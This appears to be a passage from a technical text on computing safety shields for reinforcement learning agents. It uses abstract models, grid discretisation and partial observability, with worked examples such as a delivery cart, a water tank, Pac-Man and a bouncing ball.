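Let α be a function that assigns an abstract state α(s) to every real state s. For the cart, α keeps only the cell and the speed. It maps a cart in cell 3 at speed 1 to the pair (3, 1), whatever its battery level, destination and parcel colour, so each abstract state stands for 120 real ones.

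The abstract model contains a transition if at least one of the merged real states has it:

Tα(x, a) = {α(s′) : s′ ∈ T(s, a) for some s with α(s) = x}

Similarly, an abstract state is unsafe if at least one of the real states merged into it is unsafe. The result is an over-approximation of the real system. In *AbsSynthe*, Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2014) apply the same rule to digital circuits. They call the result a conservative abstraction and note that it gives the environment more power than it really has.

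### Why the guarantee carries over

The proof needs three conditions:

1. Every real step has an abstract counterpart. If s′ is in T(s, a), then α(s′) is in Tα(α(s), a).
2. Each action keeps its meaning. If the shield allows an action in α(s), the agent can take that action in s.
3. Every unsafe real state maps to an unsafe abstract state.

The two rules above ensure the first and third conditions. A designer who writes the abstract model by hand has to check all three.

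To use the shield on the real system, a program looks up α(s) for the current state s and allows only the actions that the shield allows in α(s). Suppose α(s₀) lies in the winning region of the abstract model, and take any path s₀, a₀, s₁, …, sₙ that the shielded agent can produce. By the first condition, α(s₀), a₀, α(s₁), …, α(sₙ) is a path in the abstract model. The shield allowed every action on this path, so the path stays in the abstract winning region and α(sₙ) is not unsafe. By the third condition, sₙ is then not unsafe. The agent also never gets stuck, because the shield allows at least one action in every abstract state of the winning region, and the second condition ensures that the agent can take that action.

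The proof covers one finite path at a time and uses no probabilities. It works for any number of real states, even infinitely many, as long as the abstract model is small enough to solve. If the agent can win the abstract game, it can win the real one, but losing the abstract game proves nothing about the real system.

The second condition is that merging states must not give the agent any new moves, although it may give the environment extra ones. Suppose a model merges two crossings, and a robot can turn left at only one of them. If the abstract agent could turn left at the merged crossing, the shield might allow a move based on an escape route that doesn't exist. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) warns that redefining the actions and transitions of a game can strengthen or weaken either player.

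An alternating simulation is a relation between two games that respects this difference between the players. Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi set out the theory of such relations in 1998. *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (2012) gives faster ways to compute them and lists reducing the state spaces of games as one of their uses. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) uses a version for physical systems that tolerates an error ε. The designer can make ε as small as desired, but a smaller ε requires a larger abstract model.

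### Leaving out a variable without loss

Omitting a variable loses no information relevant to safety if the variable affects neither the retained variables nor the safety label (whether a state is unsafe). All the real states merged into one abstract state then have the same label, and a given action leads from any of them to the same abstract states.

In this case, the backward search from the unsafe states gives the same result on both models. At the start, a real state is in the set of unsafe states exactly when its abstract state is. Suppose the two sets agree after i rounds. The next round adds a real state s if every action has an outcome in the set. The abstract outcomes of α(s) are exactly the images of the outcomes of s, so the round adds α(s) exactly when it adds s. The dangerous states therefore match, and so do the actions that the shield allows.

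The variables left out can depend on the ones kept. Driving drains the cart's battery, so the battery level depends on the speed, but this is harmless as long as the speed doesn't depend on the battery level. On this assumption, and the same one for destination and colour, the reduction from 2,160 states to 18 is exact. The small shield allows 42 of 54 state-action pairs, which correspond to 5,040 of the 6,480 pairs in the full model. A shield computed on the full model would allow the same 5,040.

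Now suppose the battery does affect the motion: when it is empty, the motor stops working and "accelerate" never raises the speed. The 18-state model still contains every real transition, because it already allows "accelerate" to leave the speed unchanged. The shield remains safe but becomes a little too strict. It blocks "accelerate" from cell 3 at speed 1 even when the battery is empty and the action would do no harm. If a low battery weakened the brakes, however, the shield might no longer be safe, because the cart could make a move that the model lacks.

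### Merging states that behave differently

A designer can shrink the cart's model further by merging speeds 0 and 1 into "slow" and calling speed 2 "fast". Six cells and two speed classes give 12 states. If the cart is slow in cell 3 and takes the action "accelerate", it may now stay in cell 3, move to cell 4 and remain slow, or move to cell 5 and become fast. The first outcome requires speed 0 and the last requires speed 1, but the abstract model no longer distinguishes these speeds.

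The only dangerous state in this model is "fast" in cell 5, which is the same state as before. The winning region hasn't changed, but the shield allows only 39 of the 54 pairs of cell, speed and action. It blocks three harmless choices, all by a cart that is standing still:

| Choice at speed 0 | What can really happen | Why the shield blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate from cell 3 | The cart reaches cell 4 at most | At speed 1, it could reach cell 5 at speed 2 |
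| Accelerate from cell 4 | The cart reaches cell 5 at most | At speed 1, it could go over the edge |
| Coast from cell 5 | The cart stays where it is | At speed 1, it would go over the edge |

The third restriction makes no practical difference, because braking also leaves a stationary cart in place. The other two can prevent a delivery. A cart that stops in cell 3 or 4 stays there forever, because it can move again only by accelerating, which the shield blocks. A cart that keeps rolling at speed 1 can still reach cell 5 and brake there. The number of blocked pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much a merger hinders the agent.

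Dropping the speed leaves six states, one for each cell. "Brake" can move the cart forward by one cell from any cell, because a cart at speed 2 might do so. From cell 5, every action can send the cart over the edge, so the first round of the algorithm adds cell 5 to the dangerous states. The second round adds cell 4, since braking there may lead to cell 5. After the sixth round adds cell 0, every cell is dangerous, so no shield exists.

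| What the model retains | States | Dangerous states | Allowed pairs of cell, speed and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,160 | cell 5 at speed 2 | 42 of 54, for each combination of the other details |
| Cell and speed | 18 | cell 5 at speed 2 | 42 of 54 |
| Cell, and whether the speed is 2 | 12 | cell 5 at speed 2 | 39 of 54 |
| Cell only | 6 | all | none |

In the six-state model, a cart that starts in cell 0 and always brakes can slide forward six times in a row and fall off the track. A real cart can't do this. It slides forward while braking only if its speed was 2, and the slide leaves it at speed 1, so braking again stops it. Each step of the abstract path is possible from some real state, but the real state where one step ends is not one from which the next step is possible.

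Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2012), in *Counterexample-guided Planning*, describe the designer's problem as finding an abstraction that is coarse enough to be tractable but fine enough to preserve at least one winning strategy. The cart's abstraction yields no shield until it includes one extra bit, whether the speed is 2, which is enough to produce a usable one.

### Finding the variables that matter

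If the model consists of written rules, a program can find the relevant variables by following the dependencies backwards. It starts with the variables in the safety requirement, adds every variable that their rules use, and repeats this step for the added variables until it finds no new ones. The cart's requirement uses the position. The rule for the position uses the speed, and the rule for the speed uses only the speed itself and the agent's action. The search ends with position and speed, so all other variables can be left out.

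This analysis is quick, and if the rules are right, leaving out variables this way loses nothing relevant to safety. But it may keep too many variables, because a variable stays in the model if a rule mentions it, even if its value never affects safety. The analysis also can't show that a single bit about the speed would be almost as good as the exact value. And it needs the rules, which aren't available from a simulator that only returns the next state.

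Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement instead starts with a very coarse model and adds detail only when the model fails. The method comes from program verification. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues generate the first abstract model automatically from the program's control structures. If the abstract model contains a violation, they check whether the real program can produce it. If it can't, the violation is spurious, and they use it to decide where the model needs more detail.

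*Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) extended the method to games. In verification, a counterexample is typically a single run that goes wrong, but in a game it is a strategy the environment can use to respond to anything the agent does. Checking whether such a strategy works in reality is harder. The paper's algorithm operates on sets of states, so it also applies to systems with infinitely many states.

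For the cart, the method could start with the position alone. The environment wins this game by sliding the cart one cell after every "brake". On the real cart, this strategy fails the second time the agent brakes, because the cart is then at speed 1 and stops. The failure indicates that the model must distinguish speed 2 from the lower speeds. Splitting each cell this way gives the 12-state model, in which the agent wins from every starting state except "fast" in cell 5.

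A method that checks only whether the agent can win would stop here, with a shield that traps stationary carts in cells 3 and 4. To recover the three lost choices, the designer has to keep refining after the first success and also separate speed 0 from speed 1.

*Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) distinguishes two ways of using a spurious counterexample. One is to split the abstract states where it originates, as in the cart example. The other is to add components of the system that the first description left out. The paper's own method, for continuous systems, computes which states the system can reach and, without needing a counterexample first, refines the parts of the model that prevent it from finding a controller for the given specification.

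Brenguier and colleagues built a tool of this kind for circuits whose state consists of many bits. At first, their model hides all the bits and records only whether the circuit is in its initial state, in a state known to be lost, or in a state the environment might use on its way to a win. Each refinement makes one more bit visible, preferably one whose next value depends on bits already visible.

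To track how much it can determine from the current model, the tool also computes a set of abstract states from which the environment might be able to force a violation, and a smaller set from which it certainly can, whichever of the merged real states the circuit is in. The truly dangerous states include everything in the smaller set and nothing outside the larger one. In the cart's six-state model, the larger set contains every cell on the track and the smaller set contains none of them, so the tool can't tell which cells are dangerous. In the 12-state model, both sets contain only "fast" in cell 5, and because they are identical, the winning region is proven to be exact.

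On the vast majority of the benchmarks from a 2014 synthesis competition, the tool was fastest without abstraction. In that mode, it used a compact representation of large sets of states and could handle circuits with several tens of memory bits and a few hundred gates. On some benchmarks, only the version with abstraction finished. Brenguier and colleagues suspect that abstraction did poorly because low-level circuit descriptions no longer show how the designer structured the system. They also suggest that abstraction works better on programs dominated by data than by control logic. A designer who knows that the parcel's colour does not affect braking has the kind of structural knowledge that these circuit descriptions lack.

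### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shields from abstractions that a designer supplies. An observer function f assigns each state of the real MDP a label that contains only what matters for safety. An automaton then reads the sequence of labels and actions and enters an error state if the designer considers the sequence impossible. The automaton is an abstraction of the MDP if it never enters the error state on a sequence that the MDP can produce. This is the first condition of the transfer proof, stated for whole runs instead of single steps. The automaton can have finitely many states even if the MDP has infinitely many or the designer knows the MDP only approximately.

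In the hot-water tank example, the agent opens and closes the inflow valve and has to learn how to save energy. The heater's energy consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The abstraction omits consumption because it affects neither the level nor the valve, and the agent learns how consumption depends on the level by trial and error.

The abstraction must still describe how the level can change. Given the known limits of inflow and outflow, the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and fall by up to 1 litre per second while it is closed.

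The specification needs only three labels for the water level to check that the tank neither runs dry nor reaches 100 litres: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. The three-second rule applies to both the open and the closed valve, so the specification must also track the current setting and whether it has lasted one second, two seconds, or three or more, which makes six cases.

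Combining the specification and the abstraction gives the game with 602 states. Six valve cases and 100 water levels would account for 600 of them. The other two are collecting states. One represents all violations of the specification. The game enters the other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, when the observed behaviour contradicts the abstraction, and the agent then wins automatically. Without this rule, the environment could win by making moves that the real tank can't make, such as filling up through a closed valve. With it, the guarantee ends as soon as the real tank does something outside the abstraction.

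Most of the 602 states turn out to be winning. The resulting shield amounts to two limits:

| Decision | Worst case over the next three seconds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 2 litres per second flow in and nothing flows out | level at most 93, since 93 + 3 · 2 = 99 |
| Close the valve | nothing flows in and 1 litre per second flows out | level at least 4, since 4 − 3 · 1 = 1 |

When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4. Neither limit appears in the specification, which includes only the top and bottom of the tank and the three-second rule. Both limits follow from combining these rules with the possible flows. Installing a different heater changes the best policy without changing the shield.

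### Minimal interference relative to the abstraction

The shield sometimes forbids closing the valve although the level might stay constant and no harm would follow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every blocked action is risky in some MDP that fits the abstraction. Any shield that enforces the specification on every such MDP must therefore block these actions too, so theirs interferes the least.

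In the cart's 12-state model, for example, the shield blocks "accelerate" when the cart is slow in cell 3. The constructed MDP has the 12 abstract states and the edge as its real states, and it gives equal probability to every outcome the abstraction allows. From "slow" in cell 3, "accelerate" has three outcomes, so it leads to "fast" in cell 5 with probability 1/3. From there, "brake" has two outcomes and sends the cart over the edge with probability 1/2, while the other two actions do so with certainty. Allowing "accelerate" when the cart is slow in cell 3 would therefore create a risk of at least 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6, whatever the agent does afterwards.

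Unlike the cart in this MDP, a real cart standing still in cell 3 can't reach cell 5 in one step. But the 12-state model is consistent with both, so a shield that works for both has to block the action. A shield therefore interferes minimally only relative to its abstraction. A model with separate speeds 0 and 1 rules out the constructed MDP, and its shield allows the stationary cart to accelerate.

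The abstraction also determines whether the learner needs the shield's internal state as an extra input. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the learner does not need it if the specification concerns only the current label and the current state of the real system determines the abstract state. The cart's shield meets both conditions, so its learner can train as if no shield existed. The tank's shield does not meet both, because the valve rule depends on the past.

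### Four experiments with shields from abstract models

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their method on grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank. They used a precise model of the environment for the grid worlds, so these experiments provide little evidence about abstraction. They do show that the way the shield handles the agent's choices affects learning. The agent could submit a ranking of up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The learning algorithm could then learn from every rejected action as well as the one carried out, making up to four updates in a single step. On the 15-by-9 grid, only the agent with a ranking of three and no penalty for rejected actions found the shortest path. On the 9-by-9 grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward.

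The car had to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. Its state was two coordinates and the sine and cosine of its heading, and it learned with a deep Q-network. The shield received only the sides of the car on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

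The distance of 60 pixels is plausible for such a coarse model. In each step, the car moves 3 pixels and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so its tightest circle takes 48 steps and is 144 pixels long, with a radius of about 23 pixels. A car heading straight for a wall therefore needs roughly 23 pixels, plus some room for its own size, to turn parallel to it.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent controls a submarine and sees only the screen image. It must surface before its oxygen runs out, and while it still has enough oxygen, it must not surface without a rescued diver. The shield uses only the submarine's depth, its oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board, leaving out variables such as the enemies and the score. The researchers read these values directly from the simulator. The shielded agent broke neither rule and scored about as well as the unshielded one. A real submarine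 would need sensors for these values, and the guarantee would depend on the sensors' accuracy.

For the water tank, they created a concrete MDP in which energy consumption had several local minima. Computing the shield took less than a second. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms, found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but took considerably less time with it.

Alshiekh and colleagues report that computing each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the water tank took at most two seconds, but these systems were small or had simple rules. They say the main drawback of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They consider this need unavoidable whenever the allowed actions depend on the state.

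### Pac-Man without the dots

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) applied the same kind of pruning to a much larger model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. Their shields limit the risk of each action instead of eliminating it, but this doesn't affect the choice of variables. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each dot is either present or gone, so every additional dot doubles the number of states.

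The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player, so Jansen and colleagues leave them out and keep only the positions of the player and the ghosts and whose turn it is. For the classic maze, this reduces the model from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The ratio of 10³⁸ is about 2¹²⁶, the number of ways 126 dots can be present or absent. Leaving out the dots introduces no error if the ghosts' moves don't depend on them, as in Jansen and colleagues' model.

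The same separation works for the second example, a warehouse where forklifts collect packages from shelves. Whether a shelf still holds a package matters for the reward but not for collisions between forklifts.

A model with 10¹² states was still too large to check as a whole. Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead and computed the shield for each position separately, which let them ignore ghosts too far away to reach the player within those steps. They also analyzed each ghost separately and then combined the results. Each model then had about a million states. The largest maze, 27 by 25 cells with four ghosts, required 269,426 checks, which took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

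Of these reductions, only the omission of the dots carries over unchanged to a shield with an absolute guarantee. Such a shield has to cover more than the next ten steps, since a ghost that is far away now may arrive later. Treating the opponents separately can also fail. Suppose two hostile drones approach the learner's drone from opposite ends of a corridor. A shield that accounts for only one of them allows an escape toward the other, so no direction satisfies both shields. The second drone's position affects safety, so a model that omits it isn't an abstraction in the sense of the transfer proof.

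Jansen and colleagues also merged states when they learned how the ghosts behave. They divided the maze into zones relative to each ghost, such as near or far and north or south, and pooled all observations in which the player was in the same zone. Pooling makes a transition graph more conservative, because a move a ghost made once counts as possible whenever the player is anywhere in that zone. But it averages probabilities, and the average may be too low for one position of the player and too high for another.

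## Building the abstract model of a continuous system

A position, speed or temperature can take any real value, so no program can list the possible transitions of a continuous system one at a time. But a program can merge states, as in the smaller models of the cart. The most direct way is to divide the range of each variable into intervals. This splits the state space into boxes, or cells, and each cell becomes one abstract state.

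### The grid method

In an invented example, a thermostat must keep a tank at 60 °C or more and below 70 °C. Every minute, it sets the heater to on or off. The temperature then rises by 1 to 3 degrees if the heater is on, or falls by 1 to 2 degrees if it is off. A shield with access to the exact temperature could allow "on" below 67 degrees and "off" at 62 degrees or above.

Suppose each cell is 2 degrees wide. From the cell 64–66, "on" leads to a temperature between 65 and 69, so the model contains a transition to each of the three cells that overlap this range. From the cell 66–68, "on" can take the tank to almost 71 degrees. The shield therefore blocks "on" in the whole cell, although "on" would be safe at 66.5 degrees. A cell counts as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe, and the safety game then runs on the cells as on any other finite model.

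| Width of a cell | Cells | "On" allowed | "Off" allowed | The agent has a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 1 | never | never | no shield exists |
| 5 degrees | 2 | below 65 | from 65 | nowhere |
| 2 degrees | 5 | below 66 | from 62 | from 62 to 66 |
| 1 degree | 10 | below 67 | from 62 | from 62 to 67 |

Splitting a cell can make the shield more permissive but never less, because it separates states that the model had to treat alike. However, halving the cells' width doubles the number of intervals for each variable, so with k variables it multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ.

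In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) include a transition from one cell to another if some point in the first has a positive probability density of moving to some point in the second. The density can be positive even though each exact value has probability zero. They prove that a shield for the cells is also a shield for the continuous system. Their proof is the transfer proof from the previous section, where α(s) is the cell that contains s.

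Under their definition, a run is safe if the system is in a safe state at every moment when the agent chooses an action. If something can go wrong between two choices, the model's state has to include it.

### Enclosing every outcome

For the thermostat, simple addition gives the range of outcomes, but most systems are harder. The main example of Brorholt and colleagues is a bouncing ball, a hybrid system, meaning one that combines continuous motion with sudden jumps. The ball's state consists of its height and velocity, and the ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds the agent decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The agent should use few hits but must never let the ball come to rest.

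A program can decide whether the ball can get from one cell to another, but this may take doubly exponential time. If the equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, the question becomes undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case.

Reachability analysis follows the whole cell forward in small time steps and computes an enclosure, a region guaranteed to contain every outcome. The enclosure may be larger than necessary, because extra transitions only make the shield stricter, but it must not leave out any outcome, because a missing transition can make the shield unsafe.

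Brorholt and colleagues computed such enclosures for the ball with JuliaReach, a reachability tool, after replacing the probabilities with sets of possible outcomes. They compared the result with a cheaper method that simulates the ball from a few sample points in each cell:

| Method | Width of a cell | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.02 | 2 points per variable | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
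| Simulation | 0.02 | 4 points per variable | 2 min 14 s | no violation found |
| Simulation | 0.01 | 4 points per variable | 19 min | no violation found |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | no shield for the starting state |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

Only the last shield has an absolute guarantee, and it took about 130 times as long as simulation with four points on the same grid of 3.6 million cells. With the longer time step, the enclosures were so loose that the starting state appeared dangerous. With cells 0.02 wide, JuliaReach couldn't prove that any safe strategy existed. The ball is an easy case for this kind of analysis because its equations are linear.

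### Simulating from sample points

The simulation method places n evenly spaced points along each of the k variables, giving nᵏ points per cell. For each action, it simulates one period from every point and records the cells where the simulations end. It treats randomness as another variable to sample, or uses the worst case if the designer knows it, such as the greatest loss of speed at a bounce.

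Every transition that the method records is real, but the method may miss some. To estimate how many, Brorholt and colleagues simulated 100 million random steps of the ball. With three points per variable and cells at most 1 wide, the model contained more than 99% of these steps. A run of 120 seconds has 1,200 decisions, so if the model lacked 1% of steps, it would miss about 12 per run. Brorholt and colleagues argue that a shield often tolerates such small errors because it works with whole cells.

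They tested each shield on an agent that picked actions at random, because a trained agent might have learned to avoid danger and so need the shield less often. A million runs without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that the risk is at most about 5 in a million per run. For the ball, they report a risk of at most 1 in a million, which would take about five million runs to show. If a run lasts 120 seconds, a risk of 5 in a million would allow about one dropped ball in nine months of continuous play.

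This statistical guarantee holds for the agent they tested. An absolute guarantee covers every agent, including one that learns to spend its time in the states where the model lacks a transition.

Three larger examples were a car that follows another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. Halving the cell width increased the number of cells for the car from 190,000 to 1.5 million. The slowest shield to compute, for the oil pump, took 5 hours and 23 minutes. None of the shields obtained for these systems led to a violation in the tests.

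The voltage converter example shows that passing a test is weak evidence that a model has no missing transitions. On the coarsest grid, sampling two points per variable produced a shield that passed the test. With three or four points, the method found additional transitions, and the starting state was dangerous on that grid. The method had produced the first shield only because its model lacked these transitions. On finer grids, it produced a shield whether it sampled two, three or four points per variable.

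The shield also worked better when the agent had it from the start. In the car example, an agent that trained with the shield had 39% lower costs than one that received it only after training. An agent that trains without the shield may learn to rely on actions that the shield later blocks.

### Uppaal Coshy

*Uppaal Coshy* automates this method. It accepts any model written for Uppaal, a program for analysing timed and hybrid systems, even if the model calls external C code. Since the tool can't identify every source of randomness in such a model, it lets the simulator draw random outcomes and repeats each simulation m times.

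This makes it easier to miss a transition. For the thermostat with 1-degree cells, suppose every rise between 1 and 3 degrees is equally likely. In the cell 67–68, the tool would sample at 67 degrees and just below 68. The tank can realistically reach 70 degrees only from the second point, and it does so in half of the simulations from there. One simulation per point would miss the danger half the time, while 20 per point would miss it about once in a million. Rare outcomes are even easier to miss. If a faulty relay adds 10 degrees once in 1,000 minutes, there is a 96% chance that all 40 simulations will miss it.

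The user can leave variables out of the grid, but the simulator still needs a value for each, so the tool uses the variable's initial value. Suppose a low battery weakened the cart's brakes, but the user left battery charge out of the grid and the model started with a full battery. No simulation would show weak brakes. *Uppaal Coshy* warns that a careless omission can make the shield unsound. As a rule of thumb, it recommends omitting only variables that always have the same value when the agent acts, or that merely record performance.

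A grid also needs outer limits, and a fast ball may exceed them. The tool assigns all states outside the grid to one extra cell, which the user can declare safe or unsafe. Declaring this cell unsafe produces a stricter shield, which forbids hitting the ball when it is already moving too fast.

A table with an entry for every cell uses a lot of memory, which matters on a small embedded controller. Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so a second program merges them into larger boxes and stores the result as a decision tree. Each branch of the tree compares one variable with a number. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the table.

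| System | Time to compute the shield | Cells | Boxes after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 24 |

In 10,000 test runs per system, no shield let a violation through. For the ball, this bounds the risk at 0.053% per run with 99% confidence, a much weaker bound than a million runs would give. (The summary of the benchmarks has "at least 99.47%" safe, apparently a slip for 99.947%.)

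Merging cells saves memory but not computing time, because the tool still has to simulate every cell first. Choosing better variables saves both. When the tool described the ball by its mechanical energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity, it needed only 1,300 cells and five seconds, and merging left 79 boxes. Energy changes only when the ball is hit or bounces. With height and velocity, even a much finer grid can leave no safe action.

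### A proof that covers all real values

Fulton and Platzer need no grid because their proof treats the variables as symbols and so covers all real values at once. Their example is a car that follows another. Let d be the gap between them and c the speed at which it is closing. The following car can drop back, which reduces c at rate A, or close in, which increases c at rate B. It makes a new choice at least every T seconds. The verified controller may always drop back, but it may close in only if

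d − cT − BT²/2 ≥ (c + BT)² / (2A)

The left side is the gap that remains after the car closes in for T seconds. The right side is the distance the car then needs to bring the closing speed to zero. With A = 2 and B = 1 metre per second squared, T = 1 second and a closing speed of 4 metres per second, the left side is d − 4.5 and the right side is 6.25, so the car may close in only if the gap is at least 10.75 metres.

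Somebody has to find such a condition before a theorem prover can check the proof. If the equations are right, the guarantee is absolute during learning, and with a safe fallback policy it extends to the learned policy.

Fulton and Platzer tested the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, ordinary Q-learning crashed in 10,492 cases and kept a steady distance from the car in front in 72. The policy trained under the monitors never crashed, but it kept a steady distance in only 473 cases and lost the car in front in all the others.

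In another experiment, the gap suddenly shrank by 2 units with a probability of 5%. The equations don't include this jump, and the policies trained under the monitors crashed from between three and seven starting states. When the probability of a jump was 50%, there were 41 crashes, or 34 if the learner received a reward for returning to states that the equations describe. Fulton (2019) later argued in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* that a single accurate model is not enough for systems in complex and varied environments.

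### Learned dynamics and a recovery policy

If the equations are unknown, the agent can estimate them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance is large where the agent has little data.

The method starts with a simple backup controller and a set of states that this controller provably never leaves. Before each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its chosen action and the backup controller then took over. For every future step up to a fixed horizon, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the backup controller's set, the agent may act. Otherwise the backup controller takes over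 immediately.

These ellipsoids serve the same purpose as the enclosures in reachability analysis, but they leave out unlikely outcomes, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The designer sets a risk for each step, and these add up, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step gives a bound of 10% over 1,000 steps. Checking the per-step risk by simulation with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 runs for every decision, so Goodall computes the ellipsoids with formulas.

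The bound also depends on two assumptions about the learned model. The first is that its error estimates are correct. They were not early in training, when the shielded agent violated the safety constraints. The second is that the predicted states closely follow a normal distribution. In the tasks with obstacles, statistical tests rejected normality for each of the last nine steps of a 20-step prediction. The tests used 5,000 points and so could detect slight deviations, but even these may matter for a bound of 1 in 10,000, which depends on extreme outcomes.

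By the end of training, Goodall's agent was safe in all five training runs on each of the ten tasks. The method still required some knowledge of the dynamics, because someone has to design the backup controller and prove which states it never leaves. For the hardest task, a simulated hopping robot whose state consists of 11 numbers, Goodall derived the controller from the simulator's own dynamics. The set of states this controller never leaves was so small that the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot never fell, and all its reward came from staying upright.

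## Shields when the agent cannot see the whole state

All the shields so far require the current state, which they look up in a table or insert into a formula. A robot with a noisy sensor or a short field of view cannot observe its exact state. Its shield has to compute which states are possible and allow only actions that are safe in all of them.

The standard model for an agent that cannot see the whole state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends an MDP with a finite set of observations and, for each state s and observation z, a probability O(z | s) that the agent observes z in s. The agent receives only the observation.

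An agent could use its past actions and observations to compute a belief, which gives each state a probability, such as 70% for one and 30% for another. This requires every probability in the model. The belief support is the set of states with a probability above zero. The agent can compute it from the same history using only the transition graph and the list of possible observations.

### Updating the belief support

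Suppose the support is B, the agent takes action a and then observes z. The new support is

B′ = {s′ : s′ ∈ T(s, a) for some s ∈ B, and O(z | s′) > 0}

To update B, the program follows every possible transition under a from every state in B, then discards the resulting states in which z could not occur.

Suppose the cart has no speedometer and its position sensor reports only whether it is in the rear half of the track (cells 0 to 2) or the front half (cells 3 to 5). The cart starts at rest in cell 1. Each pair below gives a cell and a speed:

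| Action | States it may lead to | Sensor | New support | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | rear | (1, 0) | all three |
| Accelerate | (1, 0), (2, 1) | rear | (1, 0), (2, 1) | all three |
| Accelerate | (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 2) | front | (3, 1), (4, 2) | brake |
| Brake | (3, 0), (4, 0), (5, 1) | front | (3, 0), (4, 0), (5, 1) | brake |
| Brake | (3, 0), (4, 0), (5, 0) | front | (3, 0), (4, 0), (5, 0) | brake, coast |

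By the end, the cart is standing still somewhere in the front half. It might be in cell 5, where accelerating could send it over the edge, and neither braking nor coasting produces new information, so the shield keeps it there forever. A sensor that reports the exact cell would prevent this, because the cart moves forward by its new speed, so the difference between two successive cells is that speed.

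Hiding a variable from the agent is different from leaving it out of the model. The six-state model, which leaves out speed, has no shield. If the model includes speed but the agent sees only the cell, a shield exists for every starting state except cell 5 at speed 2.

### A safety game on sets of states

For the cart, the shield can allow the actions that are safe in every state of the support. This works because braking is safe throughout the winning region, so the shield always allows at least one action. Some other systems have no action that is safe in all the possible states.

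Suppose a robot is at a door to a ledge. If it goes through, it ends up either at a point L, with the drop on its left, or at a point R, with the drop on its right. From there it can only step left or right. One step takes it over the edge and the other takes it back to the door. A robot that can see the drop can choose the step back to the door, so its shield lets it through. In the dark, the robot can't tell which point it has reached, so its support after going through the door is {L, R}. Either step may then take it over the edge, so the shield has to keep it at the door.

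The safety game therefore must run on supports instead of single states. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks one of the observations that can follow. A support is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. The backward search works as before and finds that {L, R} is dangerous. If the robot carries a lamp, the two points produce different observations, so the support behind the door is either {L} or {R}, and the shield lets the robot through.

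Junges and colleagues prove that a belief is winning if and only if every other belief with the same support is. For safety, this follows from the product formula for the probability of a path in fully observed models, with an extra factor for the belief in the path's first state and one for each observation. Changing the belief without changing its support changes the first of these extra factors but not whether it is zero, so the same paths to unsafe states remain possible.

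They also prove that every nonempty subset of a winning support is winning, since ruling out states can only help. A program can therefore store just the largest winning supports. However, the union of two winning supports may not be winning, as in the case of {L, R}.

For more complicated goals, supports carry too little information. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) considers the goal "from some point on, never visit q₁" in a system with two states, q₀ and q₁, and no informative observations. The system reaches q₁ with probability one, so the agent can't achieve the goal. But the support becomes {q₀, q₁} and remains so, and an analysis of supports has to label the whole pair good or bad. The paper shows that either label gives wrong answers in some models. Supports are enough for the goal "never reach an unsafe state", because any support that contains an unsafe state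 counts as unsafe.

### The number of supports

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports. Observations reduce this number, because after each one the support contains only states that fit it. For the 18 states of the cart on the track:

| What the sensor reports | Possible supports |
|---|---|
| The exact cell | 6 · (2³ − 1) = 42 |
| The half of the track | 2 · (2⁹ − 1) = 1,022 |
| Nothing | 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 |

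The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is. In the benchmarks of Junges and colleagues, a maze with 37 states and four observations has about 1.1 billion supports, while a rock-collecting task with 331 states and 65 observations has only about 350,000.

*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) lists deciding whether an agent can stay safe with probability one as EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve the problem in exponential time but none can solve every case in polynomial time. The lower bound comes from games with partial information, because for safety it again makes no difference whether chance or an opponent picks the outcomes.

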